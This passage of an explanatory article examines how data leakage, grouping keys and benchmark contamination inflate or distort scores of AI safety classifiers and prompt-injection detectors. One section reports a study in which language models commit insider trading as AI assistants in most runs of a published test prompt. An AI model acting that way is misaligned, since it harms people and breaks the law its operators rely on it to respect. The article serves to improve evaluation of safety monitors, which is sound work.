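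They also tested the detectors on a third collection, from a 2019 competition. The versions trained on the original tweets both scored about 47, much closer to the 44 and 35 from the author split than to the 73 and 80 from the corrected random split. The versions trained on the new dataset did better, scoring 52 and 54, but this was still more than 20 points below their scores on that dataset's author split. Separating authors removed only one source of inflated scores, since the training and test tweets still came from the same collections.

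### Peptide families

Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, ran a more controlled comparison in biochemistry. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some of them kill bacteria. Because evolution changes existing sequences in small steps, databases contain families of similar peptides with similar effects. The team took 11,059 peptides and trained a linear model and a small neural network to predict how much of each peptide is needed to stop *E. coli* from growing.

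Their software, Refnd, connects any two peptides whose sequences are at least 50% identical and divides the network into families. It assigns each family to either training or testing, then deletes any training peptide that is still connected to a test peptide. The deletions shrink the training set, so the team cut the training sets for the other splits to the same size. They repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured potency, where 1 is perfect.

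| Split | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| Groups from MMseqs2, an older clustering tool | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 |

The three splits ranked in the same order in all ten repetitions. MMseqs2 left many close relatives on opposite sides, and its scores were between those of the other two, as one would expect if relatives in the training data were raising the scores. The neural network's score also dropped more than the linear model's. Its lead of 0.065 under the random split became a deficit of 0.011, which is well within the variation between repetitions. A more flexible model can make more use of relatives, so a random split favours it.

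### When sharing a scenario counts as leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) classifies cases like these under a common scheme. It defines leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the correct answer that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. This relationship inflates the score because it won't exist in the population the researchers are making claims about.

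Three of the eight types of leakage in their scheme matter most here. The first is duplicates, such as the word-for-word identical rows in BeaverTails, which a random split would scatter across the training and test sets. The second is preprocessing the training and test data together, as both hate-speech teams did. The third is non-independence, where different rows in the two sets come from the same patient, author, family or scenario. Paraphrases fall somewhere between duplicates and non-independent rows. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a software guide based on the same scheme, treats near-duplication and shared units as one phenomenon at two levels.

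Kapoor and Narayanan don't count dependence between training and test items as leakage if the claim is about data where new items depend on old ones in the same way. This is close to Rabinowicz and Rosset's condition for unbiased cross-validation. The same score can therefore be accurate for one claim and inflated for another. If a guard gets 96% on a random split, its developer can fairly say that it recognises 96% of new wordings of the requests in the dataset. The random split doesn't support the broader claim that the guard recognises harmful requests with 96% accuracy.

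Their survey found 22 papers that reported leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies by May 2024. Eleven of the 41 entries mention non-independence, and one of these, on satellite imaging, found problems in all 17 studies it examined. These counts come from reviewers who were looking for errors, so they don't measure what share of all studies is affected.

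Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed studies that tried to predict civil wars. Complex models had seemed to beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, but their advantage disappeared once the leaks were removed, much as it did for peptides. The leaks in the civil war studies were of other types, such as filling in missing values before splitting the data.

### Is the new test just harder?

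A lower score under a scenario split doesn't prove that leakage inflated the score under an example split. The held-out scenarios might be unusually difficult, or removing them might leave the training data with too little variety. DataEval notes that a hard task and a small training set are both real problems, but neither is leakage. Little similarly argues that removing a person's recordings can remove part of the pattern the classifier needs to learn.

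The estimate should include this difficulty when a tool will diagnose new patients or a guard will face new scenarios. It would still help to know how much of a drop in performance comes from no longer having sibling examples in the training data, and several experiments offer evidence on this.

Lavertu and colleagues compared test peptides within a single random split. For the 1,494 test peptides with a training peptide at least 80% identical to them, the correlation was 0.631 for the linear model and 0.729 for the neural network. For the 231 with no training peptide more than 50% identical to them, it was 0.448 and 0.498. A loss of variety in training can't explain this gap, because both groups were tested on the same models with the same training data. The more isolated peptides could be harder to predict for some other reason, and 231 is a small sample. But the neural network's 0.498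 on them is almost the same as its 0.505 under the Refnd split, so both methods give similar estimates of how well it does without close relatives.

Researchers can also test whether leakage inflated a score by deliberately reintroducing the leak. *Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features* reports an attempt to reproduce five publications on software that predicts how good an image or video will look to people. The reimplemented methods did far worse than the publications had claimed. When the team added the suspected data leaks, they got the published scores in four of the five cases, which is strong evidence that leakage caused the high scores.

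A similar experiment would work for a safety classifier. The researcher would keep the test rows fixed and train the classifier twice, once with siblings of those rows in the training data and once with the same number of rows from other scenarios. Because the test would be equally hard both times, if the classifier did better with the siblings, the researcher could attribute the difference to them rather than to the difficulty of the held-out scenarios.

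A test can be made too hard, however. Besides random splits, Søgaard and colleagues tried two deliberately difficult kinds of split on their seven language tasks. One put the longest sentences in the test set. The other picked a random sentence and held out its nearest neighbours, which is somewhat like holding out a scenario, although neither method used scenarios. They checked how well each split predicted performance on new text. The typical error (root mean squared error, on a scale where 1 is a perfect system and 0 is a random baseline) was about 0.17 for random splits, 0.12 for splits by length and 0.10 for splits by neighbourhood.

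The difficult splits were therefore better guides on average, but holding out neighbours still gave too high a score on four of the seven tasks and too low a score on the other three. When predicting the emoji in a tweet, the system did slightly worse than the random baseline on the held-out neighbours but somewhat better than the baseline on tweets from a later day.

To get the difficulty about right, Lavertu and colleagues suggest sampling the data the model will receive in use, measuring how far each item is from the nearest training item, and choosing the similarity threshold that gives the test set about the same distances. For a guard model, this would require a sample of recent traffic and a measure of how similar two requests are. A measure based on shared words would miss paraphrases that use different words, and could also group a harmless question about killing weeds with a threat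 to kill a neighbour.

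## The case for holding out whole sources and writing fresh tests

A scenario split takes its training and test data from the same sources. The held-out requests are new, but the same people or software wrote them in the same format, on the same topics, and labelled them by the same rules. Some researchers think this makes the test too easy. A classifier can learn patterns specific to a dataset without learning what makes a request unsafe, and attackers have no reason to write in the dataset's style.

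Suppose a collection combines ten sources with 100 scenarios each. Four sources contain only unsafe requests, four contain only safe ones, and two are half and half. This isn't far-fetched, since 11 of the 17 datasets in Fomin's evaluation are one-sided. A classifier that could tell the sources apart by their style, and had learned nothing else, would label every row from the eight one-sided sources correctly and half of the rows from the other two. Its accuracy under a scenario split would be

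0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%

A detector that relied only on familiar style would average about 50% on a source it had never seen. Real detectors also lose accuracy on new sources. Arango and colleagues retrained hate-speech detectors on more varied authors, and the detectors still scored over 20 points lower on a different collection than on new authors from the collection they were trained on.

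### A ladder of hold-outs

Researchers can choose how unfamiliar to make a test. The table lists six options, roughly from the least to the most demanding.

| Held out | Explanation that a good score rules out | What could still inflate the score |
|---|---|---|
| Single examples | The classifier only repeats the labels of rows it has seen | Other versions of the same request in training |
| Whole scenarios | It only recognises requests it has met in other wordings | The source's format, style, topics and labelling rules |
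| Whole sources | It relies on the habits of particular datasets | Attack techniques and kinds of harm that all the sources cover |
| An attack category, such as role-play jailbreaks | It only knows the techniques in its training data | A definition of "unsafe" that the training and test data share |
| A policy | It applies one fixed set of rules, whatever policy it receives | Earlier exposure to the test items |
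| A freshly written test | It saw the test items in training, or its developers tuned it to them | Close resemblance between the new items and older ones |

Holding out a policy only makes sense for a guard that takes a written policy as input, as Llama Guard does. The researcher gives the guard rules that differ from those used to label its training data and checks whether its answers change accordingly. A fresh test also reduces the risk that the test prompts were in the pretraining data, the huge amount of general text a language model learns from before anyone fine-tunes it as a guard. If a benchmark has been on the web for years, its prompts may be in that text.

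A higher rung doesn't necessarily include the ones below it. Two datasets can share scenarios if their builders started from the same list of harmful requests, so holding out one of them doesn't guarantee new scenarios. Image researchers had this problem with Rotated MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each source shows the digits at a different angle. The usual version makes every source from the same 1,000 digits. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) treats this as a leak and gives each source its own digits. A fresh test can also repeat old scenarios, because someone writing new prompts may well ask about patio weeds.

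### WILDS and DomainBed

Machine-learning researchers call the study of held-out sources domain generalization. A domain, which is roughly the same as a source, is a set of data collected under particular conditions, such as the scans from one hospital. The aim is to train a model on several domains and have it do well on one it wasn't trained on.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which conditions change between training and use. It compares scores under familiar and new conditions for standard models trained the usual way, by minimising the average error over all training examples. The table gives five of the results on a scale where 100 is perfect, though the measure differs between rows.

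| Task | What is new in the test | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Naming animals in camera-trap photos | camera | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding wheat heads in photos of fields | place and time | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Predicting the biological activity of molecules | scaffold (core structure) | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| Completing computer code | code repository | 75.4 | 67.9 |

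The molecule result comes closest to comparing a random split with a scenario split. Several molecules can share a scaffold, much as several prompts can share a request, and the familiar-conditions score comes from a random split. Separating the scaffolds lowered the score by about a fifth, even though there were fewer than four molecules per scaffold on average.

WILDS also includes a dataset of toxic comments, which is closer to what guards do, but its split doesn't hold out a source. The models classified 92.2% of comments correctly on average but only 56.0% for the demographic group they did worst on, even though every group appeared in training.

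These figures can't show how large a typical drop is, because Koh and colleagues chose the datasets for their large drops. For example, WILDS includes Amazon product reviews with a change of reviewers, but it leaves out changes of product category or time and a set of Yelp reviews, because many of the omitted changes caused only modest drops.

By then, researchers had invented many training methods meant to help with new domains, often by discouraging a model from using features that vary between the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested eight of them against ordinary training on seven image datasets, holding out one domain at a time. In their testbed, DomainBed, every method got 20 random tries at finding good settings. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

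Ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the held-out domains, almost the same as the 67.2% for CORAL, the best specialised method. Ordinary training also beat the published results of earlier methods on four standard datasets, probably because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, randomly altered the training images and tuned carefully. Koh and colleagues likewise found little benefit from specialised methods on new domains. On the hospital task, CORAL scored 59.5% and ordinary training 70.3%, although both figures varied by six to eight points between runs. Fomin has since tried domain-generalization methods on classifiers for malicious prompts.

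A researcher who has held out a source can't use it to choose settings, such as a guard's threshold, without spoiling the test. DomainBed compared two alternatives. Choosing settings on spare rows from the training sources gave the 67.0% for ordinary training. Holding out each training source in turn and choosing the settings that did best on average gave 63.8%. Most of the difference comes from one artificial dataset in which the relationship between image and label changes from domain to domain. Without it, the averages are 69.5% and 68.7%. Koh and colleagues found that choosing settings on unfamiliar domains worked as well or better in WILDS, perhaps because its datasets tend to have many more domains.

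### How pretraining changed the picture

The DomainBed result no longer describes the strongest image models, which start from far more pretraining. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) used five of DomainBed's datasets to test CLIP, a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. CLIP averaged 71.5% on held-out domains with no further training, 65.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 78.1% with the best specialised method. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore made it worse on new domains. The comparison is less even than DomainBed's because Teterwak and colleagues used the settings each method's inventors recommended instead of tuning all the methods equally.

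They then divided the test images by how closely CLIP had matched each one to its correct label before any fine-tuning.

| Training | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, test domain held out | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, a specialised method, test domain held out | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training data includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

The poorly matched images are harder for every model, including one that trained on the test domain. But holding out the domain also hurts performance more on these images. CLIPood is 6 points behind the model trained on every domain on images CLIP had already learned well, and 19 points behind on images it hadn't. Much of the apparent success on new domains therefore depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

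It may also be wrong to call the domains new. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, distinguish sample contamination, where the training data contains near-copies of test images, from domain contamination, where it contains other images in the same style. Earlier researchers had removed the near-copies from a large set of web images and found that CLIP still did well on drawings and paintings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million images (about 12 million) were drawings, paintings or similar. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, it did noticeably worse on drawings.

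Removing near-copies, like splitting by scenario, leaves the style of the test data in training. Holding out a dataset during fine-tuning may not remove that style either if the guard is built on a pretrained language model, because the pretraining text could include similar prompts.

### Reworded questions and GSM1k

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much such exposure matters in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They used a strong language model to reword test questions until a standard check for shared strings of text no longer flagged them, then fine-tuned older models on the rewordings. Llama 2 13B's score rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions and answer options still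 raised its MMLU score to 80.9%.

This was an extreme case, because the models trained on a version of each test question, and in the MMLU experiment they went through the material 16 times. A scenario split would have prevented all of this overlap, because the training and test questions were the same scenarios in different words. The overlap can be much smaller in ordinary datasets. Yang and colleagues found rewordings of 79 of the 5,000 test questions in the training set of MATH, a harder maths benchmark, and that is too few to change a score by much.

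*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K with 1,205 problems, to find out how much real models had benefited from exposure. Zhang, Da and colleagues paid people to write problems without help from a language model, discarded those on which a second person got a different answer, and matched the rest to GSM8K by the number of steps and the size of the answers.

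They also checked that the new test, GSM1k, wasn't harder than the old one. When shown one new problem among four old ones, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Harder questions were therefore unlikely to explain a lower score on GSM1k.

Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop, and Phi-2, which lost 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems. Those models are now old and grade-school arithmetic is no longer a serious test, but the result shows that a well-matched fresh test can confirm an old score as well as undermine it.

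Copies of the test questions explained only part of the drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K test questions tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest (0.36), and one of the most affected models assigned them relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it. Deduplication can't correct for choosing a model by its benchmark score, and neither can a new split of the same benchmark if its scores have already guided that choice.

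### Training on half of a benchmark

Yang and colleagues tested models on the same questions they had reworded. A scenario split raises a different question, whether training on versions of some items also improves scores on the others. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*.

They first looked for what they call semantic duplicates, which are training items that share a test item's underlying problem, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Olmo 3 suited this search because its developers publish its training data. The team searched all of the data from its later training stages and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 GB of text. Software picked out the training items most similar in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates.

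Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. The standard filters the team tried, even when combined, removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

The team then split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. MuSR contains long reasoning puzzles such as murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic contains logic-grid puzzles. The last column gives accuracy on another benchmark meant to test similar skills. Ranges cover different ways of rewriting the items.

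| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Half used for training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | nothing | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | rewritten versions | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| MBPP | nothing | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | rewritten versions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
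| ZebraLogic | nothing | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | rewritten versions | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |

On MuSR, training on rewritten versions of some puzzles raised scores on the other puzzles by 20 to 22 points, as much as on the puzzles the model had trained on. On MBPP the gain was 7 points, but each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so chance could explain it. On ZebraLogic there was no gain, and one way of rewriting the puzzles made the model worse.

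The MuSR result shows that scenario splits can miss the effect of familiarity with a benchmark. Random and scenario splits of the puzzles and their rewritten versions would both have given a score of about 86%. About 20 points of that score came from training on other items from the same benchmark, but a researcher who ran both splits, as Little recommends, would have found no gap and might have concluded that familiarity had not raised the score. By contrast, a scenario split would have caught the 14-point gap for exact copies of MBPP exercises.

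Topic alone doesn't seem to explain the gains. After fine-tuning on the non-duplicate training items closest in meaning to MuSR puzzles, Olmo 3 scored between 65% and 69%, about the same as before.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the MuSR gains shallow because they didn't carry over to the related benchmark. The evidence for this is weak, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on that benchmark, where guessing gives about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard to reveal any improvement. The rewritten MBPP exercises did raise the score on a related coding benchmark by nearly 12 points. The model also learned from worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, and gained more from better teachers. Some of the improvement on MuSR could therefore be real skill at solving mysteries.

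The team also tried a smaller dose. They estimated from the MBPP duplicates that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples that included four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR puzzles. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 puzzles than models fine-tuned on clean data. Olmo 3 showed no difference after five passes, and part of its later gap came from the clean model getting worse. The two Qwen models already showed a clear difference after five passes. Four versions in 10,000 examples is realistic for a single item, but the 500 versions together made up 5% of the data, and the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

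None of these models was a guard, and the size of the effect could be quite different for guards because labelling a prompt takes one step, while solving a mystery takes many. To run a similar experiment, researchers would train a guard on versions of half the scenarios in a safety dataset, then test it on the other half and on a second dataset with the same labelling rules. If the guard improved on the other half but not on the second dataset, it would have learned patterns specific to the first dataset.

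### Can publishing a safety prompt make models behave worse?

Contamination usually makes a model look better than it is, but Libert and Henselmans (2026) argue in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View* that it can also make one look worse. The full account, the Aithos Foundation's *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, describes a test based on a published prompt from 2023 in which an AI assistant has a chance to commit insider trading. The researchers made 200 variants of different lengths and ran each one 100 times on every model. With the published wording, Llama 3.3 broke the law in over 85% of runs and Qwen 3 in about 31%, but both almost never did so with much shorter variants.

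Others can check these rates against the public data, but the rates don't show that exposure caused the bad behaviour. The researchers didn't measure whether the prompt was in any model's training data. Some older models also behaved worst near the published wording, including Claude Haiku 3, whose training data should predate it. Qwen 3 did about as badly on new wordings of similar length, which suggests that length or structure matters more than familiar words. The prompt may just be good at provoking bad behaviour, which would also explain why researchers published it. A companion post, *published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, calls the cause an open question.

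### A new source also changes the labels and the difficulty

Critics of source hold-outs reply that a new source differs in more than style. Its builders may define "unsafe" differently, and its requests may be harder for any classifier to judge. A lower score on the new source could come from any of these differences.

Labelling rules can change a guard's score a lot. Counting "controversial" as safe instead of unsafe changed the largest Qwen3Guard model's F1 on ToxicChat by 14 points. If two datasets disagree about 15% of requests, a guard that has learned the first dataset's rules perfectly will score 85% on the second. Calling the missing 15 points a failure to recognise harm would be misleading.

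Koh and colleagues trained a model on wheat fields in Europe and tested it on wheat fields in North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to count, so they also trained a second model on a mixture that included the test regions and ran both models on the same images. The second model scored 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for the model that had never seen those regions. Harder images can't explain this gap because both models were tested on the same ones.

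Koh and colleagues made this comparison for only four of their ten datasets in the main results. The 23-point drop for tumours compares images from different hospitals, so part of it could be due to one hospital's images being harder to classify. In another case, models that predicted which people stopped by New York police were carrying weapons did worse for some racial groups and locations. Training on those groups or locations didn't help, which suggests the new conditions weren't the problem. The researchers think the data for those groups and locations was noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

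A safety team could use the wheat method on a guard. Suppose the guard scores 92% on new scenarios from its own sources and 70% on a new source. The team trains a second guard with some of the new source's scenarios included, and it scores 84% on the same test rows from that source. Roughly 8 of the 22 lost points would reflect difficulty and 14 would reflect unfamiliarity. But the second guard could also learn the new source's labelling rules, so those 14 points include any disagreement over labels. To separate unfamiliarity from label disagreement, the team would have to relabel the test rows under the original policy and score the first guard again.

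The result also depends on which source is held out. In PACS, one of DomainBed's datasets, ordinary training scored 97.8% when photographs were held out and 78.0% when cartoons were. There are usually few sources to choose from. The tumour dataset's 455,954 images, for example, come from only five hospitals.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves question whether some of these tests are realistic, since anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label a small set of them. When a new kind of attack appears, a guard's operator could likewise label some examples and update the guard. The held-out score would then measure how the guard performed before the update, when the new attacks were already getting through.

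## What counts as one scenario

A scenario split depends on its grouping key, the rule that decides which rows belong together. If the key misses a link between two rows, they can land on opposite sides of the split and inflate the score, just as under a random split. If the key links rows that have little in common, the rows merge into a few large groups that are hard to divide into balanced folds.

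### Keys that dataset builders record

Benchmark builders who create the variants themselves can record which request each row came from. Jeon and colleagues group rows by the exact text of the question. This links all the answers to a question, regardless of the model or attack method, but it doesn't link different wordings of the same question. That could matter because some of their source collections overlap.

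*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tests whether the safety filters on image generators treat English dialects equally. The team had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 standard English prompts in five dialects, which made 27,696 prompts including the originals. An exact-text key would count each version as a separate scenario. When the team trained its own filter, it kept each base prompt and its five dialect versions on the same side of the split. Dropping the versions as duplicates would have been a mistake, because one existing filter flagged 15.6% of the safe prompts in standard English and 43.8% of the same prompts in Chicano English.

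*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tests whether AI tutors give in when a student insists on a mistake. It groups its data by "trap family", which is a misconception together with its correction and a plausible-sounding argument for the mistake. Each of the 360 families produces nine conversations, one for each combination of three levels of student confidence and three kinds of pressure, such as an appeal to class notes. The test set has 252 families, and the other 108 are for calibration and for refining the grading rubric. These 108 don't train a classifier, but a rubric refined on some conversations about a misconception could still fit other conversations about it unusually well.

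The choice of grouping key also affects error bars. Kasneci and Kasneci found that failures were concentrated in a small number of families. Yet their 95% interval for one tutor under one kind of pressure, 17.9% plus or minus 2.7 points, is what the ordinary formula gives for 756 independent conversations. The conversations came from 252 families, with three in each. If the correlation within a family were 0.5, the interval would be about plus or minus 3.9 points.

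### Near-duplicate clusters, step by step

When nobody has recorded where the rows came from, researchers have to reconstruct the links from the text. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, describe a way to do this for the 12,111 prompts they use to evaluate Gate, their company's prompt-injection detector. The four prompts below show how it works and how it goes wrong.

| Row | Prompt | Label |
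|---|---|---|
| A | What poison should I put down to kill the rats in my shed? | safe |
| B | What poison should I put down to kill the rats in my yard? | safe |
| C | What poison should I put down to kill the cats in my yard? | unsafe |
| D | Which pellets get rid of rodents in an outbuilding? | safe |

The method starts by cutting each prompt into shingles, which are overlapping strings of five characters. Ignoring capitals, row A begins with "what ", "hat p" and "at po". Rows A, B and C each have 58 characters and therefore 54 shingles. The Jaccard similarity of two prompts is the number of shingles they share divided by the number that appear in either one:

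J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

Changing "shed" to "yard" replaces five shingles, and so does changing "rats" to "cats". Row D shares only two shingles with each of the others, both from the end of "rats in" or "cats in". The similarities are

- A and B: 49/59 ≈ 0.83
- B and C: 49/59 ≈ 0.83
- A and C: 44/64 ≈ 0.69
- D and any other row: 2/99 ≈ 0.02

Comparing every pair among 12,111 prompts would take about 73 million comparisons, so the next step uses a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function gives each shingle an effectively random number, and the software keeps only the smallest number for each prompt. Two prompts get the same smallest number if they share the lowest-numbered shingle in their combined set. Every shingle in that set is equally likely to have the lowest number, so the chance of a match is exactly J.

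Repeating this with 128 hash functions, for example, gives each prompt a list of 128 numbers. The software can cut the list into 16 bands of eight and compare only prompts that have at least one identical band, a technique called locality-sensitive hashing. The chance that a pair becomes a candidate is

1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁶

This is about 98% for A and B, 56% for A and C, and practically zero for A and D. The software can then check how similar the candidates actually are. Goehausen and Sousa set their version to link prompts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more.

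The last step before splitting is to merge linked rows with the union-find algorithm. Every row starts in its own group, and each link merges two groups. The link between A and B puts them in one group, the link between B and C adds C, and D stays alone. Goehausen and Sousa also merge pieces of the same long prompt, although every prompt in this evaluation fits in one piece. They then assign the groups to folds with stratified group k-fold.

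A person would have grouped A, B and D, which all ask about killing rats at home, and kept C apart. Because the method doesn't recognize D as a paraphrase, D can end up in the test set while A is in training. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that their key will fail if a prompt is heavily paraphrased or its language or encoding is changed.

Merging A and C is a chaining error. Their similarity is below 0.8, but B connects them. In a large dataset, such chains can continue, one changed word at a time, until a group contains requests that share only their sentence structure. Chaining leaves fewer groups to split, though it doesn't leak test rows into training. It also means the classifier will rarely have to distinguish a new request about cats in a test fold from one about rats that it saw in training. A group with both safe and unsafe labels is a warning sign. Goehausen and Sousa look for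 near-duplicates with conflicting labels across datasets and relabel them by hand, and a similar search would find row C.

Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because catching D would require a threshold of 0.02, which would probably merge most English sentences of this length. Goehausen and Sousa plan to add sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to represent what a text means. Kim and colleagues measured similarity with the text half of CLIP, and their results suggest that choosing a threshold will still be hard. The Chicano English versions of unsafe prompts had an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals, far above the 0.41 between two different unsafe prompts from the same category. For safe prompts, the two figures were 0.61 and 0.56. An embedding model built for comparing sentences might be better at separating dialect versions of a prompt from different prompts.

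A weak key can also make leakage look smaller than it is. Goehausen and Sousa take their headline scores from a random split, but also run a grouped split and use the difference in F1 to estimate leakage. They note that if the key finds no near-duplicates, the grouped split is another random split and the difference doesn't measure leakage. The same is partly true of a dataset whose variants are mostly paraphrases or translations, because the key would leave most of them on opposite sides in both splits.

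### The same photographs on both sides

A grouping key can work as intended and still group examples by the wrong part of the input. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, 2026) found this in MSSBench, a benchmark for models that take both images and text. Each of its 300 cases has a safe photograph, a hazardous photograph and two wordings of one request. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food but unsafe if the food is spoiled. Pairing each photograph with each wording gives four rows per case, or 1,200 in total. These rows use 578 different photographs, and each photograph has the same label wherever it appears.

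The team first grouped the rows by request text, with 60% for training, 20% for setting the threshold and 20% for testing. The two wordings in a case are different texts, so the split assigned them separately and would put them in different parts 56% of the time (1 − 0.6² − 0.2² − 0.2²). In the actual split, 702 of the 1,200 rows (58.5%) shared a photograph with a row in another part, so a classifier could do well by remembering photographs.

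The team found that a table of image file sizes and their labels could predict held-out labels with 100% accuracy without using the image contents, because all 578 files had different sizes. In one place they describe this test as keeping each photograph on only one side of the split, but the lookup could work only if the same photographs appeared on both sides.

Zhang and colleagues compared two detectors built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba. One is a probe that uses the image's activations, which the model has already computed. The other, a safety pass, runs the model a second time with the request inside a safety policy and fits a probe to the result. The team chose thresholds intended to flag 5% of safe rows. The table shows the results when the team grouped by request and when it kept each photograph on one side of the split.

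| | Split by request | Split by photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: AUROC | 0.982 | 0.899 |
| Probe: unsafe rows caught | 88.0% | 29.9% |
| Probe: safe rows flagged | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Safety pass: AUROC | 0.947 | 0.913 |
| Safety pass: unsafe rows caught | 76.1% | 55.8% |
| Safety pass: safe rows flagged | 9.4% | 3.3% |

With the split by request, the probe caught 12 percentage points more of the unsafe rows than the safety pass and raised fewer false alarms. With the split by photograph, the safety pass caught 26 points more than the probe. This matters to a developer choosing between them because the safety pass adds about 96 milliseconds per request, roughly 400 times as much as the probe, and the split by request made the faster detector look more accurate too.

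The two probe scores are close to a fair comparison. The probes have the same design, read the same model and use the same target false-alarm rate. But the test rows differ, and the layer may differ too, because the team chose it by its score on each training set. Chance is unlikely to explain the 58-point drop from 88.0% to 29.9%. If half of the roughly 240 test rows (a fifth of 1,200) are unsafe, the 29.9% is uncertain by about eight points in either direction, or somewhat more if errors cluster. A second version of the request split, with slightly different handling of the text, gave 84.0% instead of 88.0%.

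VSCBench, a similar benchmark, is a useful comparison because only 2% of its rows shared a photograph across the request split. The probe's AUROC hardly changed there, from 0.883 to 0.890, but the share of unsafe rows it caught fell from 51.6% to 41.3%. The reversal on MSSBench did not occur with SmolVLM2, a smaller model. With that model, the probe stayed ahead under both splits, though its detection rate fell from 88.9% to 40.3%.

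Grouping by the wrong key can also make a score too low. Zhang and colleagues took 198 photographs from a third benchmark, MOSSBench, each with one harmless and one harmful request. Grouping by request put the two rows for a photograph on opposite sides of the split, with opposite labels. Probes that had memorised the photographs then did much worse than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.11 and 0.29.

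### Hiding part of the input

Researchers can look for these problems by training a classifier on only part of the input. If the label is supposed to depend on a photograph and a request together, a classifier trained on only one of them should do badly. The MSSBench probe was already this kind of classifier. It used only the activations for the image, which can't contain any information about the request because the request comes after the photograph in the model's input. Its AUROC of 0.899 on new photographs shows that most of the labels can be predicted from the photographs alone.

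Running the same check under two grouping keys helps separate leakage from broader patterns in a dataset. The fall from 0.982 to 0.899 is roughly what the probe gained from recognising particular photographs. The rest of its success comes from visual patterns that carry over to new photographs, which no regrouping of the rows will remove.

For the MOSSBench pairs, the team instead replaced the photographs with a plain grey image, this time keeping both members of each pair on the same side of the train/test split. A probe given the grey image and the request reached an AUROC of 0.965, slightly better than the 0.939 of a probe given the real photograph and the request. The grey-image probe still reached 0.976 on the 133 pairs without any word from an 80-word list of hazards, so obvious danger words weren't the explanation. The harmful requests apparently differ from the harmless ones in sentence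 structure and in what they refer to.

A low score on such a check doesn't prove that a dataset is clean, because the partial-input classifier may be too weak. A simple classifier that used only the colours in different parts of each photograph reached an AUROC of 0.586 on MSSBench, not far above guessing, even though the photograph completely determines the label.

Zhang and colleagues then built a test that no partial-input classifier can pass. They paired each safe and hazardous photograph with a request to act and a request only to describe the picture. Of the four combinations, only the request to act on the hazardous photograph is unsafe. A classifier that reads only the text can rank this row above the two descriptions but can't distinguish it from the harmless request to act. Counting a tie as half, its AUROC can't exceed

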